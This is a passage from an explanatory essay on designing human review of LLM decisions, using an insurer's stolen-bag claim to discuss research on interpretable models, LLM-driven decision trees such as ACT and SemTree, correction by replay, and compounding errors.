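*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what such a second reader finds. In six literature reviews, researchers had decided which of 1,044 papers looked relevant, and LLMs then made the same decisions independently. The researchers examined 108 disagreements and attributed five to human error, though one of those was doubtful. In one case, two people had missed a study whose main subject was exactly what they were looking for, and both LLMs had found it. Most of the other disagreements came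 from LLM mistakes, vague criteria or abstracts that left out relevant information.

So a person would have had to recheck about 22 flagged papers to correct one human mistake. That is a poor yield, but careful researchers had already missed these mistakes. The models were also small and cheap, and a stronger one would probably raise fewer false alarms. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend using LLMs to double-check human decisions but say the benefit still needs testing.

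This order of work requires a person to read every letter, which removes most of the savings the insurer bought the system for. It also misses any error that the person and the system both make, as happens when one LLM checks another.

A sensible compromise is to hide the LLM's entry from the clerk only on claims that the confidence score or a random audit has already sent to a person, and only for fields that need interpretation. The clerk would read the letter and decide about the police report without seeing what the LLM entered. The clerk could just confirm the date and the value on the form, since LLMs copy those reliably.

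### A review screen for the stolen bag

For the stolen-bag claim, the clerk should see the whole letter. Passages saved time in the CSIRO experiment because the articles were long, but a traveller's letter fits on one screen. Passages also can't show that the letter leaves something out. A search might well return the words "reported to the hotel", and a clerk who saw only those words could not rule out that the letter mentions a visit to the police station later on.

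Next to the letter, the screen should ask a question without suggesting its answer:

```
What does the letter show about the police?

( ) The traveller or somebody else contacted the police
( ) Nobody contacted the police
( ) The letter does not settle this

Note: a report to a hotel, airline or tour guide
does not count as contact with the police.

Mark the words in the letter that support your answer.
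```

No option is preselected, and "does not settle this" takes no more clicks than the others. To choose the first option, a clerk has to find words in the letter that support it, and the closest ones here name a hotel. The note is there because no screen layout will help a clerk who misunderstands the rule.

The screen shows the LLM's "yes", the sentence it quoted as support, and any warning from the automatic checks, such as "the word 'police' does not appear in this letter", only after the clerk has answered. It doesn't show a paragraph of justification. If the insurer wants one, it should also ask the LLM for the case against the entry. When the clerk and the LLM disagree, a second clerk gets the letter and both answers, without being told which answer is the LLM's. If the second clerk also chooses "does not settle this", the field changes to "unknown" and the insurer reruns the rule,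 which no longer pays the claim.

The experiments provide fair evidence for showing the source and leaving out one-sided explanations, but only weak evidence for hiding the LLM's answer at first. The insurer can test the whole screen before relying on it by giving the same planted letters to two groups of clerks, one using the new screen and one using the old. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%, it needs about 93 judgments of wrong entries in each group, and more if each clerk judges several.

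## Systems in which a reviewer can correct a single step

When a clerk changes the police-report field to "unknown", the insurer stops one wrong payment. The next traveller who reports a theft to a hotel may still get a wrong "yes", because correcting an LLM's output doesn't change the LLM. To prevent the next error, the insurer has to change the system, and the side effects of that change depend on how the system is designed.

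If one prompt does the whole job, an engineer can add the sentence "a report to a hotel is not a police report". That should fix the stolen-bag claim, but the model now reads the new sentence with every letter, and it might enter "no" when a hotel called the police on the traveller's behalf. Even edits that don't change a prompt's meaning can change the model's decision. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, gave the commercial decision model Jev the same texts and labels, with the labels in a different order. Jev's choice changed in 5.8% of comparisons on two datasets and in 20% on a third, though each dataset contributed only 30 texts.

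The effects of editing a tree are more predictable. Suppose the insurer raises the limit in its seven-path tree from 1,000 to 1,500 euros. This can affect only claims that reach the value question, which are thefts within the policy period with a police report. Of these, only claims worth more than 1,000 and at most 1,500 euros switch from referral to payment. The insurer can list them from its stored forms before it makes the edit.

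### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should make important decisions with models that people can read, instead of using an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. Most of the explanations she discusses come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the second model matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first, so the second must sometimes be wrong. If the two disagree in a tenth of cases, a reader can't tell which cases those are.

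An imitation can also match a system's outputs while relying on different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that the simple model relied on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

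Complicated models also make input errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. If people mistype each factor 1% of the time, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models are more accurate than simple ones, at least when the data already come as meaningful features. In data from Broward County, Florida, three rules predicted arrest within two years about as well as COMPAS. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. She suggests that simple models often do this well because many different models fit a typical dataset about equally well, and at least one of them is probably simple. That is a reason to look for an accurate simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

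Her most useful evidence for a reviewer comes from a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The large gains came when people could interpret the results, notice faults in the data and reprocess it.

Rudin's argument works well for the insurer's payment rule, whose inputs are a date, a value and a police report. It works less well for the letter, because someone or something has to turn "reported to the hotel" into a feature before a readable model can use it. The grid data included free-text repair tickets, but the project's researchers had to construct meaningful features from them. Rudin limits her claim about accuracy mainly to structured data. She also describes image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with typical examples, such as the head of a particular bird, and lose little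 accuracy.

### Simpler models on medical-device descriptions

A simple model can classify text accurately and still be hard to interpret. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, sorted Chinese descriptions of medical devices into three official risk classes.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 88.3% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 86.0% |
| Logistic regression | 82.0% |
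| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5% |

This comparison is not fair, as Han and colleagues partly acknowledge. They used 42,000 labelled descriptions for the first three models but tested the two LLMs on only 1,000, without giving them examples or the detailed rules for each class. Both LLMs were also small, and a current large one would probably do much better. Still, the results show that an organisation with thousands of labelled cases should try a conventional model before assuming it needs an LLM.

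The conventional models were harder to interpret than their names suggest. Before they classified a description, another neural network, BERT, converted it into 768 numbers. Logistic regression then gave each number a weight, but the numbers have no labels, so a regulator learns nothing from a high weight on the 412th. Han and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features, such as words that indicate risk.

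Han and colleagues also looked for words that almost determine a decision. When a description contained "box", the logistic regression model chose the highest-risk class 97.5% of the time. They link the word to the control boxes of complex equipment. That may be right, but the model could also be relying on an accidental pattern that doesn't hold for another manufacturer. An expert who sees the word can at least question whether it should affect the decision.

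Han and colleagues gave both LLMs five out of five stars for interpretability because the models can write out their reasons. The hint experiments showed that such reasons may leave out what influenced the answer, so a high score for readable explanations is weak evidence that a reviewer can find and correct the faulty step.

### Narrow questions and a tree that combines the answers

In a hybrid system, an LLM answers narrow questions about the text, such as "Did anyone contact the police?", and its answers are the features that determine the path through a decision tree. The insurer's form and payment rule are already a simple hybrid. One forerunner is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. It first predicts concepts that people understand and then predicts the label from them, so a person can correct a concept and see how the label changes.

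A program should apply the rules that turn an LLM's answers into a conclusion, because LLMs often misapply them. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, using an expert-made procedure for judging whether a clinical trial's results may be biased. The procedure has 22 questions in five areas, fixed rules that turn the answers into a verdict for each area, and an overall verdict that depends on the worst area.

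Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised which follow-up questions applied 98.88% of the time. When it judged an area directly, its verdict matched the one reached by applying the rules to its own answers 87.61% of the time. With five areas per assessment, only 45.13% of assessments were consistent from start to finish. The inconsistent verdicts weren't necessarily wrong, but across the ten models in the study, applying the rules to the models' answers was 2% to 24% more accurate than asking for verdicts directly.

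Where experts have not written such a procedure, a program can learn the tree from labelled cases, as in *Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023). Their program runs many prompts on each case, treats the language model's responses as features, and uses CART to choose which prompt comes next. With Llama 2 7B, this raised average accuracy on 13 datasets from 73.1% for a single prompt to 84.8%, with between six and seven model calls per case. Most of the prompts consisted of randomly chosen examples, and Morris and colleagues concede that such a tree is hard to interpret. They also offer versions with written instructions at each node.

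ACT, the system built by Grari and colleagues, learns questions that people can read. For each node, it goes through this loop:

1. It starts with a neutral question, "does it belong to the positive class?", without telling the LLM what the classes are.
2. The LLM answers yes or no for every training text at the node, and a program calculates the Gini impurity of the two resulting groups.
3. The LLM compares correctly and wrongly sorted texts in each group and describes what distinguishes them.
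4. Another program, TextGrad, uses this feedback to have the question rewritten.
5. After 10 or 20 rounds, ACT keeps the question with the lowest impurity and starts again inside each branch.

For tuberculosis, the loop can change the neutral question into one about coughing blood. The table shows average accuracy with four fairly small LLMs, using the better of ACT's settings for each task. The word tree uses only the frequency of words in the text, without an LLM.

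| Task | LLM asked directly | LLM concepts and a tree | Word tree | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 62.3% | 64.7% | 78.8% | 72.8% |
| Spam | 89.4% | 73.0% | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| Attempts to bypass an AI's safety rules | 84.5% | 75.1% | 92.8% | 93.4% |
| Bank customers who leave | 49.8% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| Film reviews | 94.1% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 95.1% |

Part of ACT's lead over the directly prompted LLM comes from the labelled texts that only ACT learned from. DSPy is a fairer comparison because it also uses labelled texts, in its case to improve a prompt. ACT was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than DSPy on average.

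The word tree did best on tuberculosis, where a single symptom can be informative, and badly on film reviews, where it fails on irony and phrases like "not good". So whether a readable model needs an LLM to create its features depends on the text, and it probably does for statements like "the police were no help".

### How SemTree works

ACT's questions allow only "yes" or "no", which would force an answer to the police question for the stolen bag. Gao, Ding and Sun (2026), in *SemTree*, add "unknown" and let a reviewer correct single answers. Their system stores the questions, the answers and the tree separately:

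1. Experts or an LLM write the questions, with criteria for answering "yes", "no" and "unknown".
2. A model, which they call the judge, answers the questions for a set of cases with known outcomes and gives a probability for each option.
3. A program builds the tree from those answers, using information gain to choose each question. The most common outcome among the cases that reach the end of a path becomes the tree's decision there.
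4. For a new case, the judge answers only the questions on its path. The program saves each question, answer and probability as a trace.
5. A reviewer can open a step, choose a different answer and copy in the words that support it. The program then replays the case. If the new path includes a question that the judge has not answered, the program asks for that answer too.

The judge in most of the experiments was Jev, which is as opaque as an LLM in that nobody can see why it gave a particular answer.

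In one example, a Chinese shop advertised seaweed calcium as a "height-growth artifact". The policy bans such claims unless they concern children's development. Jev detected the claim but answered "yes" to the question about children, with a probability of 0.51, although the listing did not mention children. The system therefore missed the violation. A reviewer changed that answer to "no", and the replay detected the violation without affecting the other five clauses of the policy.

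### What SemTree's results show

The main test used ShARC, a dataset in which a system must decide whether a written rule applies to a person. The possible outcomes are "yes", "no", "irrelevant" and "more information needed". All four rows of the table use the same 8,276 cases, with Jev as the judge.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking Jev for the outcome directly | 68.23% |
| Tree built on another judge's answers | 47.87% |
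| Tree built on Jev's answers to 12 questions | 64.39% |
| The same, after adding questions aimed at its errors | 67.70% |

The final tree needed about three questions per case and got only 44 fewer cases right than the direct method. An organisation could therefore have a readable path with almost no loss of accuracy, though both methods were wrong in almost a third of cases.

The 47.87% matters to anyone who relies on a provider's model. Two judges can interpret the same question very differently. On one question, across 5,243 cases, the earlier judge answered "yes" 199 times and never "unknown", while Jev answered "yes" 2,156 times and "unknown" 1,244 times. A tree that works for one judge therefore sends many of the other's cases down the wrong branch. The trees also used different sets of questions, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap. Still, when a provider retires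 a model, the insurer may have to rebuild a learned tree, and reviewers would then have to learn the new one.

Rebuilding also changes decisions in many more cases than the ones that prompted the correction. Adding the new questions fixed 975 wrong decisions and made 701 right ones wrong, a net gain of 274. Together, these changes affected one case in five.

A second experiment came closer to testing human corrections. The first tree sorted 3,079 test messages from bank customers into 77 categories and was right 82.04% of the time. Gao and colleagues then set the threshold at which a score counts as "yes" to the value that worked best for the whole tree, and accuracy rose to 84.83%. Next, they reviewed 122 suspicious answers and confirmed 83 as errors. They retrained the judge on these corrections, reworded 14 ambiguous questions and rebuilt the tree, which raised accuracy to 86.16%.

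About two-thirds of the improvement came from the threshold, which didn't require correcting individual answers. The rest came from several changes made at once, including retraining, which can alter the judge's answers anywhere in the tree. The experiment shows that reviewers' corrections are useful training data, but it doesn't measure how much each correction helped.

The third experiment used only 65 shop listings, 18 of which violated the ban on height-growth claims. Asking a single question about the whole clause identified all 18 violations but also flagged 24 harmless listings. Asking first about the claim and then about the exception for children reduced these false positives to 5 but missed 3 violations. Total errors fell from 24 to 8, but whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a violation than to flag a harmless listing. With only 18 violations in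 the sample, the true share that the two-question tree finds could be anywhere from about 59% to 96%.

Gao and colleagues also trained an LLM to edit the trees. On 349 development cases from ShARC, its best edited tree raised accuracy from 64.47% to 73.35%. In one recorded session, the LLM changed a branch, then undid the edit when the score fell. A human editor could work the same way.

### Replaying the stolen-bag claim

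Suppose the insurer gives its seven-path tree a trace like SemTree's. With invented probabilities, the stolen-bag claim might produce this record:

```
Was the theft within the policy period?   yes  (0.99)
Is there a police report?                 yes  (0.60)
Is the value at most 1,000 euros?         yes  (0.99)
Decision: pay
```

The clerk reads the letter, opens the second step and changes it to "unknown". The replay now skips the third question, ends at path 4 and refers the claim to a person. No other claim changes.

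If the clerk instead changes a wrong "no" to "yes", as after the refused traveller's appeal, the program also has to check the value, because the original path ended before that check.

To prevent similar errors, the insurer can reword the police question so that a report to a hotel doesn't count. If the model answers each question in a separate request, the new wording can change the outcome only for thefts within the policy period, because other claims never reach the question. The insurer can't predict which of those claims will change, but it can rerun them all and read the ones that do. If a single prompt fills in the whole form, the new wording may also affect the model's answers about the date or the value, so the outcome of any claim could change.

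### Four weaknesses of the design

Researchers have measured how often single answers are wrong, how errors add up along a path and, in one case, what a learned tree leaves out. Nobody seems to have measured whether readable steps make people trust the result too much.

The trace shows how the answers led to the decision, but not how the model arrived at each answer. Grari and colleagues acknowledge that ACT still depends on an LLM, which may hallucinate or be inconsistent. But a narrow answer is easier to check against the text than a final decision. In the bank experiment, 542 of the first tree's 553 wrong decisions contained at least one wrong answer that a reviewer could have corrected. Gao and colleagues could identify those answers because they knew the right category for each message. A clerk doesn't know the category and has to find the wrong step by reading.

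Errors can also compound. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives the example of three steps that are each right 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one step is wrong in 39% of cases. The insurance benchmark *InsClaimBench* shows a similar loss. Its six models made the right payout decision in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%.

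Joy measured the effect of splitting one decision into two. Jev sorted user requests into 150 categories with 91.0% accuracy when it chose among them all at once. When it first chose one of ten broad areas and then a category within it, accuracy fell to 64.6%, and 317 of the 354 errors occurred at the first step. For a request to pay an electricity bill, for example, Jev chose "utility", while the dataset files bill payments under banking. The same split raised the accuracy of Laya, a much weaker model, from 23.1% to 33.9%.

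Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Visual Classification*, found a similar loss with images. GPT-4o recognised 65.97% of German traffic signs when it chose from the full list, but 50.10% when it worked through a tree of questions. It knew the signs well enough to answer 98.2% of the tree's questions correctly when told which sign each question was about. Part of the problem was the order of the questions. The tree asked whether a sign showed a pedestrian before asking whether it showed a pedestrian with a child, so every sign with a child ended up in the wrong class. A reviewer who reads the tree can spot and fix that kind of error.

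SemTree may have avoided such a loss on ShARC because it chose its questions and their order based on the answers Jev gave, whereas Joy used the datasets' own categories, and Elmansoury and colleagues used trees that an LLM had drafted and a person had revised. Assuming that errors are independent can also be too pessimistic. In SemTree's final bank tree, the average path had 7.42 questions, and 3.44% of the answers along the paths were wrong. If those errors were independent, 77% of paths would have had no mistakes, but 86% of decisions were right. Errors probably clustered in the same messages, or sometimes didn't change the category.

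A third weakness is that a tree can leave out something relevant. Grari and colleagues compared ACT's questions about tuberculosis with nine symptoms listed by medical sources. The questions covered five of them but left out chest pain, headache, increased sweating and loss of appetite. A learning program picks questions that help separate its training cases, so it can leave out a relevant symptom that doesn't, just as the tree learned from ten old claims had no question about value. A reviewer can't fix this by correcting an answer, so someone who knows the subject has to notice that the question is missing.

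Readable steps may hide these problems by making a decision look more carefully reasoned than it was. In one of SemTree's examples, a person asks whether they need to order a tax-credit claim form. The trace has three steps and ends in "more information needed". The third step checks whether the person fails to meet a condition, but all three possible answers lead to the same outcome. A reviewer who sees only the trace would think this question was part of the reason for the decision. Gao and colleagues found two such questions, which Jev answered for 1,786 of the test cases without affecting the decisions, and note that a reviewer can safely remove them.

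A path can also end in a prediction that is little better than a guess. One branch of the same tree predicts "no" for 445 test cases, but only 229 of them (51.5%) were "no". The trace for that branch looks as orderly as any other. An insurer could reduce the risk by showing, next to the steps, how often each path has been right in tests.

Grari and colleagues measured interpretability by the length of the paths and questions, and Gao and colleagues did not test SemTree with users. Short questions may help a clerk find an error, or they may encourage the clerk to read the trace instead of the letter. An insurer can test this by planting wrong answers at single steps and measuring how many its clerks correct.
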